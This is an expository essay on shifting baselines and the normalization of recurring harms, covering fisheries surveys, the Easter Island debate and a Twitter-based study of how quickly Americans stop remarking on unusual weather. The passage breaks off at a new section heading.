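# Shifting baselines and the normalization of recurring harms

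## What a shifting baseline is, and the first evidence from fisheries

A baseline is the past state against which a person or an institution judges whether something is normal. A shifting baseline moves with the condition being judged, so whoever relies on it underestimates the total change. The idea comes from fisheries science, and researchers have since applied it to forests, birds, weather and, in a related form, the safety standards of organisations. It is relevant to any recurring harm, including the failures of AI systems, because people can stop talking about a harm for different reasons. The harm may have shrunk, perhaps because people have learned to cope with it, or it may be as bad as ever and people no longer remember, or never knew, a time without it.

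The term comes from a one-page essay published in 1995, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", by the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly. He argued that his colleagues tended to treat the size and make-up of fish stocks at the start of their own careers as natural, and to measure later losses from there. The next generation began with a smaller stock and did the same. Suppose a stock falls by 30 per cent during each of three successive careers. From an index of 100, it drops to 70, then 49, then about 34. Each biologist sees a loss of 30 per cent and may report it accurately, but none of them sees the total loss of about 66 per cent.

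In a later essay in The Solutions Journal, Pauly wrote that people can appreciate the whole loss only by combining the declines that successive generations noticed. He added that some laws require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of, say, twenty years before, although by then it was already depleted compared with thirty years before that. Laws can therefore contain shifted baselines, and so can datasets. *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), a review by the ecologists Soga and Gaston, cites an analysis of European biodiversity monitoring which found that most schemes began late in the twentieth century, when human impacts had already reached more than half their current magnitude. Even officials who consult such records carefully will therefore use an already damaged state as their baseline.

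Others had come close to the idea before Pauly. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, the Superintendent of Fisheries Investigations in Australia, reported fishers' opinions on whether the supply of Murray cod, a large river fish, had stayed the same or was falling. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, quote his remark on how evenly opinion changed "from the younger to the older", which he took as a sign of how the stock was changing. In *Design with Nature* (1969), the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared the modern landscape with the one ancient peoples had lived in.

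Psychologists published a similar idea in the same year as Pauly's essay. Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman interviewed children in a poor Black neighbourhood of Houston, Texas, and found that many understood what air pollution was but did not think Houston had it, although the city was badly polluted. Kahn proposed that the children had no cleaner air to compare it with, and he later called this "environmental generational amnesia". The interviews alone do not settle the matter, since a child may also fail to connect a word learned at school with the air outside. Still, Kahn's explanation for schoolchildren was much the same as Pauly's for professional scientists, even though the scientists had catch statistics to consult.

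### Creeping normality, Easter Island and the frog

The American scientist Jared Diamond popularised a related idea, creeping normality, in which people accept a large change because it arrives in small steps, although they would have objected had it come all at once. The two ideas differ, though writers often conflate them. A baseline shifts because people have lost, or never had, the memory of the earlier state, whereas creeping normality can happen even when everyone remembers it. A resident may know exactly how quiet the street was twenty years ago and still accept each new bus route because no single one seems worth opposing.

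Diamond's example was Easter Island, first in a 1995 magazine article and then in his book *Collapse* (2005). The islanders depended on their forest for rollers and rope, and he wondered how they could have cut down the last tree. He suspected that the forest had disappeared over decades, too slowly for anyone to recognize a disaster.

That example is weak support for the idea. Few researchers doubt that the island lost its palm forest, but they dispute the cause and the consequences. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have argued that rats, which arrived with the settlers and ate the palm nuts, did much of the damage, and that the population did not collapse before Europeans came. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of ancient islanders and reported in 2024 that they found no evidence of a population crash in the seventeenth century. The bigger weakness is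 that nobody recorded what the islanders thought about their trees. Diamond introduced the passage with "I suspect", and it is best read as conjecture.

The story of the boiling frog deserves even less weight. In it, a frog jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly, until it dies. Real frogs do not behave like this. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that intact frogs tried to escape slowly heated water, and that a frog stayed in only if he had first removed its brain. The story also implies that the frog cannot sense slow change, whereas Pauly's biologists could measure fish stocks well but compared them with the wrong baseline.

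### Forgetting between generations and within a life

A baseline can shift in two ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In generational amnesia, no one forgets anything, but each generation takes the conditions of its own youth as normal because earlier experience was not passed on. An old fisher remembers the big groupers, while a young one never saw them and was never told about them. In personal amnesia, people forget how things were earlier in their own lives and come to believe that things have always been as they are now.

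Generational amnesia can happen no faster than people are replaced, whether through births and deaths in a village or through hiring and retirement in a profession. Personal amnesia has no such limit. A person might in principle reset their baseline within a few years, and researchers have tried to measure whether this happens with weather.

Soga and Gaston attribute the environmental cases to a lack of historical data, less contact with nature, and declining knowledge of it. The last cause differs slightly from the problem Pauly described. Someone who cannot tell a greenfinch from a sparrow has no baseline for greenfinches, rather than a lowered one, and won't notice them disappear, however quickly it happens.

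Both mechanisms can also operate when conditions improve. In his later essay, Pauly pointed to smoking in enclosed public places, which was ubiquitous in the 1960s but which young people now can hardly imagine anyone tolerating. He made the same observation about the exclusion of women and minorities from voting. In both cases the old state was harmful, and forgetting how normal it once seemed helps keep it from returning. Alleway and colleagues mention that people regard some recovering species as invasive or overabundant because they had come to see the earlier scarcity as normal. A shifting baseline thus distorts how people see both decline and improvement. Whether it does damage depends on the direction of the change and on what people do as a result.

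### Expecting, remarking, accepting

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three separate reactions to a recurring harm as one: expecting it, no longer complaining about it, and finding it acceptable. A commuter whose train is late most mornings comes to expect the delay, but she may still complain about it every time. Whether she complains also doesn't show whether she finds the service acceptable, since she may say nothing on the platform and still write to her member of parliament.

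What people expect, remark on and accept must be measured in different ways. Researchers can study expectation by asking people what they consider normal, or what they believe conditions were like thirty years ago. They can measure remarkability, the amount of comment an event or condition draws, by counting social media posts, for example. Acceptance is the hardest to observe. It shows in what people say they would tolerate and, more reliably, in what they vote for, pay for, refuse or campaign against. A fall in comment is weak evidence of acceptance, because people also fall silent when they are tired, have nothing new to add or think nobody is listening.

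Soga and Gaston keep part of this distinction. They list greater tolerance of environmental damage and altered ideas of what a healthy environment looks like as separate consequences of shifting baselines. For the second, they cite a study by Ostergren and colleagues in north-central Arizona. Excluding fire over the past century had made the ponderosa pine forests there much denser, and foresters proposed to thin them by machine and controlled burning. Rural residents, who lived near the forests, were less likely to agree. Ostergren and colleagues inferred that these residents had grown used to dense stands and had trouble seeing a heavily thinned forest as healthy.

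The inference is plausible but unproven. People who live beside a forest would also have to live with the smoke and machinery, which alone could make them reluctant. The case does illustrate how a shifted expectation might become a political position, whereas most research on shifting baselines covers only what people believe about the past. Soga and Gaston reason that people judge damage by its distance from their own baseline, so those used to a degraded environment will see further damage as less significant and feel less motivated to prevent it, which lets the damage continue and the baseline shift again. Each step in this loop makes sense, but the supporting studies mainly address the first, the loss of knowledge about the past.

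### Normalization and adaptation

People can come to react less to a harm whether or not it has become smaller. Normalization means that they come to treat the harm as ordinary while its effects persist, whereas adaptation means that the harm shrinks because they have learned to cope with it.

Residents of a town that floods every spring may be calm because they have adapted, by raising their houses and moving the wiring upstairs so that the water does little damage. If the repair bill is as high as ever and the local paper has just stopped printing it, their calm reflects normalization instead. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the damage, because surveys of mood and counts of complaints would look the same in both cases.

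Real cases usually contain some of each, and the answer can depend on whose harm is being considered. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014) describes how small-scale fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil responded as snappers, groupers and other large fish declined. Over the years, they slowly shifted to species that had been unimportant to them or that they had used only as bait, and these became their main targets. This is at least partly adaptation for fishers who still have something to sell, but nothing has improved for the groupers. The switch may even make the groupers' decline easier to overlook, since the boats still come home with fish.

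A fading reaction alone therefore does not show that people have gone numb. They could equally be responding sensibly to something that no longer hurts them as much. Calling it normalization requires evidence that the injury per event, or the total injury, has stayed the same.

### The survey in the Gulf of California

In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and her colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. In their view, researchers had widely accepted Pauly's idea in the ten years since his essay, but nobody had tested it quantitatively. Fish populations in the Gulf had declined steeply over the previous sixty years, so the oldest fishers had worked when fish were much more plentiful than the youngest had ever known.

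Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues asked fishers about species that had once been abundant but were now depleted, and about fishing sites that had once been productive. Old fishers named five times as many of these species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. If the generations did not really differ, a difference as large as either of these would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The researchers also compared each fisher's best day ever for the Gulf grouper, a very large reef fish. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, and the regression behind the comparison accounted for 62 per cent of the variation.

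The younger fishers had also seen losses, and the researchers found no sign that species and sites were disappearing more slowly in their experience than in that of their elders. The younger fishers therefore had good reason to know that fishing grounds could be depleted. Yet few of them appreciated that large species had once been common or sites close to shore productive, although people who remembered this were still alive.

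The catch figures are evidence about the fish more than about the fishers. A man who started work after the groupers had gone could not have had a great day catching them, whatever he knew about the past. The counts of depleted species also partly reflect career length, since someone has more chances to see a species disappear in forty years at sea than in ten. But a short career cannot explain why young fishers didn't know what their elders could have told them. The survey is persuasive evidence of this failure to pass on knowledge, which is generational amnesia in its strict sense. It provides little evidence about personal amnesia because it questioned each person only once. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues went on to suggest that such rapid shifts help explain why society tolerates the slow loss of biodiversity, but they had measured what fishers knew, not what fishers or anyone else would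 tolerate.

Later studies in the same sea gave similar results. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* used interviews with fishers to build a time series of abundance for each group of species that can be compared with known trends. Older fishers tended to report a greater relative decrease since 1970 than younger ones did. *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California* (2008) estimates that fishery resources in the upper Gulf fell by at least 60 per cent over fifty years, and attributes the fall mainly to overfishing and to dams upstream on the Colorado River. Soga and Gaston cite this figure as background to the 2005 survey, but it is based on the knowledge of 49 local fishers, so it cannot serve as an independent check on what fishers remember.

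At Arraial do Cabo, 73 per cent of the older fishers who worked with beach seines (long nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare in the region. Young spearfishers, unlike the older fishers, did not mention certain snappers and groupers as depleted. The belief about the shark is the clearest example of a shifted baseline in this literature, because the beginners had noticed the scarcity but explained it in a way that gave them no reason for concern.

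### When may one speak of a shifted baseline?

Differences between old and young people are easy to find and easy to over-interpret. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), the paper that distinguished generational from personal amnesia, Sarah Papworth and three co-authors set two conditions for claiming a shifting baseline: the system must have changed, and people's perceptions of the change must be consistent with the data.

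The first condition rules out cases in which the generations disagree about the past even though nothing has changed. The second ensures that the disagreement concerns the actual change. If records show that a bird has become scarcer and villagers of all ages insist that it has multiplied, their perception is wrong, but they have not adopted a more recent baseline. Both conditions must hold before a gap between older and younger people points to generational amnesia, or before a belief among long-standing residents that things were always like this points to personal amnesia.

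Papworth and her co-authors also named other patterns that can be mistaken for a shifted baseline. One is change blindness, a term from the psychology of perception for failing to notice that a scene has changed. Another is a false memory of change, in which people sincerely recall a change that never happened.

| What the records show | What people report | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A real change | Older people describe it; younger people see little or none of it | Generational amnesia |
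| A real change | People who lived through it believe that present conditions also held in the past | Personal amnesia |
| A real change | People have not registered any difference, whatever their age | Change blindness |
| No change | People recall a change | False memory of change |

Personal amnesia and change blindness are hard to tell apart because both lead a respondent to answer "no change". In personal amnesia, the person once knew the earlier state but has since replaced that memory with a newer one, while in change blindness, the person never compared the earlier state with the present one. To separate them, a researcher would ideally have a description the same person gave years ago, but hardly any study has one.

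False memories are the more serious threat to the fisheries evidence, because the usual reading assumes that older fishers remember correctly and younger ones do not know what came before. If the old exaggerated and the young reported accurately, the survey would show the same gap between generations with no shifted baseline. Fishers have a reputation for exaggerating their best day, and elderly people in many settings recall a better past. In the Gulf of California the decline was steep enough that exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it may well explain part of the factor of 25. Alleway and colleagues object more generally that researchers commonly assume recall is equally reliable across individuals, cultures and generations, although studies of memory have found otherwise. They also warn that shock at present losses can lead people to imagine a pristine past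 that never existed, and that such images have helped to erase Indigenous peoples from the history of lands they managed for thousands of years.

One case study in the 2009 paper looked at a rural village in Yorkshire, in northern England. Residents described how the numbers of common birds had changed over the previous twenty years, and younger residents were less aware of the changes than older ones. The finding seems modest, but it is valuable because volunteers in Britain have counted common birds systematically for decades, which provides a record independent of the villagers' memories. The villagers also didn't make a living from the birds, whereas a fisher who talks to a scientist about depleted stocks may be thinking about next year's quota.

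The earlier examples differ widely in how well they meet the two conditions. Easter Island meets the first, real change, because the forest did disappear, but it can never meet the second, consistency, because the islanders' perceptions are lost. The children Kahn and Friedman interviewed certainly lived in polluted air, but Kahn and Friedman did not compare them with an older generation. The Gulf of California survey meets the first condition well and the second fairly well, though some of the memories may be exaggerated.

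### An idea cited more often than tested

Alleway and colleagues report that Pauly's essay had 1,560 citations in the Web of Science database by March 2023, which they call an impressive reach for a one-page article. Other researchers have applied the concept to oil spills, disaster mitigation and the traditional uses of plants. Tests of it have been much rarer. Papworth and her co-authors complained about this in 2009, and researchers still do.

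Soga and Gaston's 2018 review is the fullest reply, citing growing evidence from several continents. In Indonesia's Raja Ampat archipelago, younger fishers recalled less past abundance and so perceived a smaller decline. In Tanga, Tanzania, younger fishers were less likely than older ones to think that catches had fallen or that stocks were overexploited. Outside fisheries, younger people in the Bolivian Amazon reported fewer locally extinct tree and fish species. On Alaska's Seward Peninsula, younger people were less aware of changes in water availability and quality. In Indigenous communities elsewhere in subarctic Alaska, older generations identified more signs of a warming climate, such as reduced snow cover.

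The agreement between such different places is the best argument that the effect is real. Exaggeration by older people is unlikely to explain all of the findings, from Tanzanian catches to Alaskan snow. But the evidence has limits, which Soga and Gaston mostly acknowledge. They did not search the literature systematically, because the research is scattered across too many fields and goes by too many names, so their review could easily have missed studies that looked for the effect and did not find it. Most of the evidence comes from fisheries. Nearly all of it compares age groups, which is a suitable way to study generational amnesia but provides little evidence about whether individuals forget. Soga and Gaston describe the causes, consequences and extent of the phenomenon as still poorly understood.

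Work since 2020 has made the doubts about the idea more specific but has not overturned it. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues, including Papworth, define the syndrome as a persistent downgrading of "normal" conditions with every generation. They consider it a practical matter for conservationists who use local people's knowledge to set targets. If people's baselines shift, targets based on their knowledge will shift too. Alleway and colleagues (2023), reviewing the field, accept that people's baselines and the state of ecosystems both vary over time. But they find empirical evidence for the "syndrome" lacking, specifically on why baselines should shift systematically and how the shift can go unnoticed. They also cite Jones et al. (2021) as a case in which shifting baselines had little or no influence on how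 people perceived environmental change.

Good evidence shows that younger people often know less about past abundance than older people do. The evidence that individuals forget what they lived through is much weaker, and the claim that ignorance leads to tolerance rests largely on argument. A convincing test of that last claim would need an independent record of the condition being judged, the same people's judgements at several points in time, and some measure of what they would tolerate. Surveys that question fishers only once, late in the decline, cannot provide all of this.

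## How quickly people reset what counts as unusual weather

Personal amnesia is easier to test with weather than with fish. Weather stations have kept records for decades, so researchers can tell how conditions changed without relying on anyone's memory, and people comment on the weather without being interviewed. However, there is no record of the baseline people use to judge the weather. Someone who calls a week in March unusually warm may be comparing it with every March of their life, with the last thirty years (the span meteorologists use for official averages) or with the last few springs. Researchers had proposed all three kinds of baseline before anyone estimated one from behaviour.

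Whether people can notice a warming climate from their own experience depends largely on how far back they compare. Someone who compares each summer with those of their childhood will find the difference growing throughout their life, but someone who looks back only five years will notice little change because those summers were nearly as warm.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate that Americans judge temperatures against the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. When an extreme temperature recurred, people stopped commenting on it after about five years, but their mood stayed low in the weeks when it occurred.

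### Two billion tweets and a decade of reference temperatures

Moore and colleagues used every tweet with a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million users. They counted a tweet as weather-related if it contained any word from a fixed list. The list included "drizzly" and "scorching", according to Route Fifty's *Why Americans Might Never Notice Climate Change’s Hotter Weather* (2019), a reprint of Robinson Meyer's report for The Atlantic. This method ignores context, so a tweet about a scorching book review would also count. As a check, the researchers classified 6,000 selected tweets by hand.

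The researchers took daily maximum temperatures from PRISM, a gridded record of American weather, and combined tweets and temperatures by county and week. They thought a week was a plausible unit because people may well have a sense of what is usual for the end of March or the middle of November. For each county and week of the year, they defined an anomaly as a departure from the average temperature of 1981–1990. The world had already warmed by the 1980s, but they chose that decade because PRISM begins in 1981.

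The tweets cover less than three years, but the conclusions could cover up to fifteen years of experience because the United States has not warmed evenly. The change since the 1980s varies by place and, within each place, by season. In the same year, a mild February may be new in one county and the sixth in a row in another, so researchers can compare the two counties instead of following one county over time.

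Such comparisons can mislead because counties differ in much besides their weather. To account for this, the researchers mainly used fixed effects, which are separate constants for each group in the data. A constant for each county absorbs any lasting difference, such as a farming population that always talks about the weather. Constants for each combination of state and calendar month absorb seasonal habits, such as what Californians usually post in December, and constants for each year absorb nationwide trends. The researchers also controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users. Because they analysed the logarithm of the number of weather tweets, a rise from 100 to 110 counts the same as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. They used the remaining variation to test whether a county talks about the weather more than it normally would when its temperature departs from the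 reference.

### How the comment fades

People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season than on the same weather where it was typical. At 22 °C, the middle of the temperature range, they commented equally on unusual warmth and unusual cold. Towards the cold end of the range, unusual cold drew more comment than unusual warmth, and towards the hot end, unusual warmth drew more.

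People in counties that had been warmer than the reference over the previous five years commented less on warm weather, and more on cold weather, than people in counties without that recent warming. The pattern was reversed in counties that had recently cooled.

To find out how far back this influence reached, Moore and colleagues fitted what statisticians call a distributed lag model. It relates the amount of comment this week to this year's anomaly and to the anomalies in the same week of earlier years, over a fifteen-year history. In outline:

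comment now = effect of this year's anomaly + effect of last year's + … + effect of the oldest year's + controls

If people get used to an anomaly, some of the later terms will have the opposite sign to the first and cancel part of it. If past weather made no difference, all the later terms would be zero. As an invented example, suppose a very cold week raises comment on the weather by 7 per cent, but each of seven earlier years with the same cold lowers it by 1 per cent. A county that had the cold in all seven years would then show almost no extra comment.

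The researchers ran the model separately for the coldest and hottest quarters of their sample, with reference temperatures below 13.6 °C and above 28.3 °C. In the hot quarter they kept only weeks with relative humidity above 80 per cent, because humidity makes heat harder on the body. In the cold quarter, people at first commented more when a week was 3 °C colder than the reference. They commented less if similar cold had occurred two to eight years earlier, and after more than five such years in a row the cold was no longer remarkable. Hot, humid weeks 3 °C above the reference stopped being remarkable even faster, though the estimates for them were less precise.

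In Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, lead researcher Frances Moore described a decline in comment on unusual weather that begins after two years and is complete after eight. This is compatible with the five-year figure, because most of the extra comment has gone by the fifth year and the little that remains is hard to distinguish from zero.

### The mood that outlasts the comment

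The decline in comments about the weather could reflect adaptation, such as better coats and heaters, or normalization. To tell which, Moore and colleagues needed a measure of harm for the same population over the same period.

They measured mood only from tweets that contained no weather words. Two standard programs, VADER and LIWC, scored the wording of each tweet, and the researchers subtracted the negative score from the positive one. Mood measured from complaints about the cold would have seemed to improve as soon as people tired of complaining, but a tweet about a football match or a landlord can still be more negative in a freezing week. Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Weather impacts expressed sentiment*, had already found such a pattern in more than three and a half billion Facebook and Twitter posts. People expressed themselves more negatively in cold and in hot temperatures,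 and when it was wet, humid or cloudy.

The mood score fell in unusually cold weeks of the cold season and in unusually hot weeks of the humid summer. It was still lower after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather. In UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore said that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

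The researchers found no sign that the weather did less harm as people commented on it less, so they attributed the decline in comments to changed expectations. They added that people who expect bad weather have good reason to prepare for it, and that if it still harms them, they may have few ways to protect themselves.

The mood scores provide evidence that the harm continues, which a claim of normalization needs. But the lack of evidence for adaptation does not show that none took place, since a partial recovery in mood could be too small to detect in the data. The two sets of results are also not fully comparable, because the researchers analysed comment by county but mood by larger urban areas, with slightly different weather controls.

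Mood is also only one kind of harm. A town that insulates its water pipes will have fewer burst pipes in the next freeze, even if its residents complain just as much. Evidence on more serious outcomes agrees with the evidence on mood. *The Language of Weather* (Young, Arthur and Williams, 2024) cites work by Mullins and White as confirming, from suicide rates and emergency department visits, that people have not adapted to rising temperatures. This strengthens the case that harm to mental health persists, but it provides little evidence about property damage or physical illness.

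### The baseline as a formula

From the cold-weather results, Moore and colleagues derived a rule for how the baseline moves. Let T(y) be the anomaly in year y for a given county and week. The baseline B(y) is a weighted average of the anomalies from two to eight years earlier:

B(y) = w₂ T(y−2) + w₃ T(y−3) + … + w₈ T(y−8)

The weights add up to one. Each is proportional to how strongly that past year reduces comment in the lag model. If bₖ is the estimated effect of the anomaly k years ago, then wₖ = bₖ / (b₂ + b₃ + … + b₈). The anomaly as people feel it is the difference between the present and the baseline:

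felt anomaly = T(y) − B(y)

The choice of 1981–1990 as the reference doesn't affect the felt anomaly, so criticism of that choice doesn't apply to it. Raising the reference by one degree lowers T(y) by one degree and, because the weights add up to one, lowers B(y) by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

The baseline excludes last year's weather, but this is weak evidence that people disregard it. Moore and her co-authors included only years in which past exposure counteracted the effect of current weather, and the first year back did not qualify. Their lag model also requires effects to change smoothly from one year to the next, so the estimate for last year may partly reflect the current year's opposite effect.

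To see how the rule works, suppose that temperatures jump by 3 °C in one year and stay there, and that each of the seven weights is one seventh. Equal weights are a simplification, since the estimated weights are larger for years two to four.

| Years after the jump | Years in the baseline that are already warm | Baseline (°C) | Felt anomaly (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 of 7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
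| 2 | 1 of 7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2 of 7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4 of 7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 7 of 7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

In the fifth year after the jump, the extra 3 °C feels like about 1.3 °C, and in the eighth it feels like nothing. The feeling fades faster if recent years count more. With made-up weights of 0.2 for each of the years two to four years earlier and 0.1 for each of those five to eight years earlier, the felt anomaly in the fifth year is 0.9 °C instead of 1.3 °C.

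The rule also applies to cooling. If the temperature dropped back to its old level in the ninth year, it would feel 3 °C too cold, although it had been ordinary a decade before. Moore described a similar effect to Route Fifty, saying that Twitter users had become used to milder winters and so complained about midwinter weeks that were not especially cold by historical standards.

Climate change is less like a single jump than a slope. If temperatures rise by a constant g degrees a year, the weather k years ago was k × g degrees cooler than today's, and averaging over the baseline gives:

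felt anomaly = g × average lag

With equal weights, the average lag is five years. If the climate warmed by 0.05 °C a year, or 5 °C in a century, the weather would feel 0.25 °C warmer than normal in both the tenth year and the hundredth. With the made-up weights above, the average lag is 4.4 years, and the weather would feel 0.22 °C warmer than normal. The formula does not include total warming. People who judged only by this kind of baseline would feel more warming if it accelerated, and they would feel none within about eight years of its stopping, however hot it had become.

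### Projecting the baseline to 2100

Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to climate simulations running to 2100 under RCP 8.5, a very high emissions scenario. They used 40 simulations from one climate model, which differ only in natural climate variability, and averaged temperatures across the continental United States, weighted by population. The temperature anomalies become very large over the century relative to the fixed 1981–2010 average, but stay only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline.

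On average, 26 per cent of the years were cooler than the moving baseline would lead people to expect, so they would feel cool even during a century of severe warming. If yearly values follow a bell curve, the average warming people feel is therefore only about two thirds as large as the typical swing from one year to the next, which would make it easy to miss.

The projection assumes that the rule holds, which it may not for several reasons. The researchers estimated the weights from cold weeks but applied them to whole years, including summers. They defended this as cautious because the cold-weather estimates were more precise and implied slower adjustment than the hot-weather ones. They also acknowledged that high emissions would bring temperatures outside the range of their data, and that the human body might respond quite differently to them. People may find it hard to regard a summer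 as normal when it is dangerous to work outdoors, even after many such summers.

Temperature is not the only sign of a changing climate. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may more readily attribute changes in snowfall, or in the timing of events such as flowering, to climate change. A gardener might therefore notice that the cherry tree blossoms two weeks early while finding the spring temperatures unremarkable. The headline that Americans might never notice the hotter weather fairly describes the arithmetic, but it goes beyond the evidence on how people notice change.

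### From comment to memory, belief and policy

A fall in the number of weather tweets shows that people find the weather less remarkable, but not that they have forgotten what it used to be like. Someone may remember the mild winters of their childhood well and still see no point in posting about the fifth icy January in a row. To establish personal amnesia, researchers would have had to ask the Twitter users what Januaries used to be like, and nobody did. The five-year figure is therefore good evidence that what people comment on adjusts far faster than generations replace one another, but only indirect evidence about memory.

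The link between what people comment on and what governments do is even less certain. Moore and colleagues argue that governments tend to act during "windows of opportunity", when public attention is concentrated on a problem, and that these windows will be short if people soon stop finding unusual temperatures noteworthy. This is plausible, but it rests on a general theory of how policy is made. On a Twitter promotional page titled *UC Davis and Max Planck Institute*, Moore said the research had not established whether people become less likely to act on climate change as they find temperatures less remarkable.

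The researchers compared counties by how many residents believed in climate change and by how warm recent weather had been relative to either the fixed or the moving baseline. Belief was related to warmth measured against the moving baseline, even after they accounted for total warming since the reference period and for differences between states. They called these results initial and said the connection needed further work.

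That regression is useful because it ties the baseline to something other than tweets. If people judged by the distant past, total warming should have accounted for the whole relationship. But the regression compares counties at one time, so it can't show whether residents' belief rose during an unusual spell and then fell as they grew used to it. Counties in the same state can also differ sharply in politics, which strongly influences belief. Popular Science cites a 2014 study in which political orientation and beliefs about global warming, including how much people thought scientists agreed, influenced whether people attributed a warm winter to climate change more than actual temperature anomalies did.

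Many earlier studies found that people are more likely to say they believe in global warming when local temperatures are unusually high. The decline in comments about unusual temperatures gives a reason to doubt that this effect will win over more and more people as the climate warms. Temperatures would have to keep departing from recent experience to sustain it.

### Newcomers, news coverage and the weaker evidence on heat

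Aaron McCright, a sociologist at Michigan State University who has studied public understanding of climate change, told Route Fifty that he was unsure what to make of the study. One of his objections was that it did not account for how long people had lived in the place whose weather they were judging.

Part of the short baseline in the main result may reflect short experience of local weather rather than forgetting. If every resident of a county judged the weather by all the years they had lived there, and the typical Twitter user had arrived six years ago, the lag model would produce a short baseline even though nobody had forgotten anything. Most users would have lived elsewhere ten years ago, so the county's weather then could not influence them. Youth would have a similar effect, since a twenty-year-old remembers little of the weather fifteen years ago, and Twitter users were younger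 than Americans in general. We cannot tell from the published estimates how much of the short baseline this explains.

McCright also raised the influence of the press. Before and during a severe cold spell in early 2019, Americans constantly heard on the news how extreme it was, and this alone might have made them tweet. The fixed effects would not remove such a burst of coverage, because they absorb only lasting habits and yearly trends. If editors lose interest in recurring cold spells before their readers do, the decline in tweets may partly reflect newsroom decisions. Moore and colleagues found that media organisations accounted for less than 5 per cent of the tweets in a sample they inspected, too few to explain the result by themselves, but they accepted that news coverage could also prompt individuals to comment. They thought public attention would be short-lived whatever the mechanism.

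His worry that computers misread tweets, for example by missing sarcasm, seems less serious for this finding. Random mistakes make a pattern harder to detect. Mistakes would produce a false decline only if they varied with the weather a county had experienced several years earlier, and it is difficult to see why they would.

Another complication is that bad weather markedly increases social media use in the United States, as Minor, Moro and Obradovich (2023) found in *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity*. Some of the extra weather tweets in a freezing week may therefore come from people who are stuck indoors and posting more about everything. This could inflate the initial response, but it does not readily explain why the response disappears after five years, since people also stay indoors in the fifth cold winter.

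The evidence on heat, which matters most for research on global warming, is the weakest part of the study. The results for hot weather depend on including only humid weeks. When Moore and colleagues added dry heat, the immediate effect on how much people commented became smaller and the estimates for past years became very uncertain. They suggested that humidity causes much of the discomfort of heat, or that restricting the sample had removed hot south-western states where air conditioning is widespread. Both explanations are reasonable, and the second would suggest that people in some places have adapted to heat. The finding that Americans stop remarking on repeated cold is well supported.

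### Storms, floods and record-breaking days

Moore and colleagues limited their conclusions to ordinary temperatures averaged over a week. They thought people might be less likely to normalize storms, droughts, wildfires and floods, which do more damage and attract more notice. Route Fifty mentions an Associated Press poll in which recent extreme weather was the main reason Americans gave for coming to accept climate change.

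Tweets about hurricanes support this to some extent. Scientific American reported on an analysis of 65 million tweets about 18 hurricanes between 2010 and 2021. In the three weeks after a hurricane, tweets mentioning climate change rose by an average of 80 per cent in the affected areas, and three months later they were still 40 per cent above their usual level. These figures describe how attention declines after a single storm. They don't show whether a region reacts less to each successive hurricane, which could happen even if every reaction is strong.

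Even heat can seem unusual when it is extreme enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Experiencing record breaking heat days affects perception of weather trends* describes research in which people who had lived through a local record-breaking day were more likely to perceive that temperatures were rising. This partly conflicts with the Twitter findings, but the two can be reconciled. A record day is hotter than anything in the past two to eight years, so it stands out even against a short baseline. People also generally learn from the news that a day has broken a record, which gives them the long historical comparison that their own recent experience lacks.

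On parts of the American coast, high tides regularly put water on the roads without causing a disaster. In *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds*, Moore and Obradovich (2020) examined 473,000 flood-related tweets from shoreline counties on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts to find the tide height at which residents of each county begin to talk about flooding. They defined this as the height at which such tweets rose by 25 per cent. In 22 counties, including those of Miami, New York and Boston, people started commenting at tides lower than the official threshold for a minor flood.

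Moore and Obradovich also looked for signs that people react less to floods as they recur. Minor floods drew more comment when the previous flood was long past than when it was recent, as one would expect if people get used to them. The researchers called this evidence suggestive and did not claim that it showed normalization. Places that flood often may also have adjusted so that each flood does less harm, and the researchers had no equivalent of the mood measure to distinguish this from normalization.

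People can fail to mention frequent floods because the floods don't affect them, not because they have grown used to them. In Wilmington, North Carolina, the tide gauge registers a minor flood every four or five days, but residents tweet about flooding only when the sea reaches a higher level, about once a fortnight. The lower floods cover only a minor, low-lying highway through undeveloped land, so most people have no reason to mention them.

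In the flood study, Moore and Obradovich used the volume of tweets to measure how seriously a flood affected people, although the temperature study had found that people can stop commenting on a harm while it continues. They acknowledged that their thresholds could be wrong because people find repeated floods less remarkable. Their word list was also crude. They checked a sample of the tweets it had picked out in three counties by hand, and 64 per cent were not about flooding. These errors did not rise or fall with the tide, so they probably did not bias the thresholds, but they make subtler effects, such as this fading of interest, harder to measure.

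### The same wind in London and in Scotland

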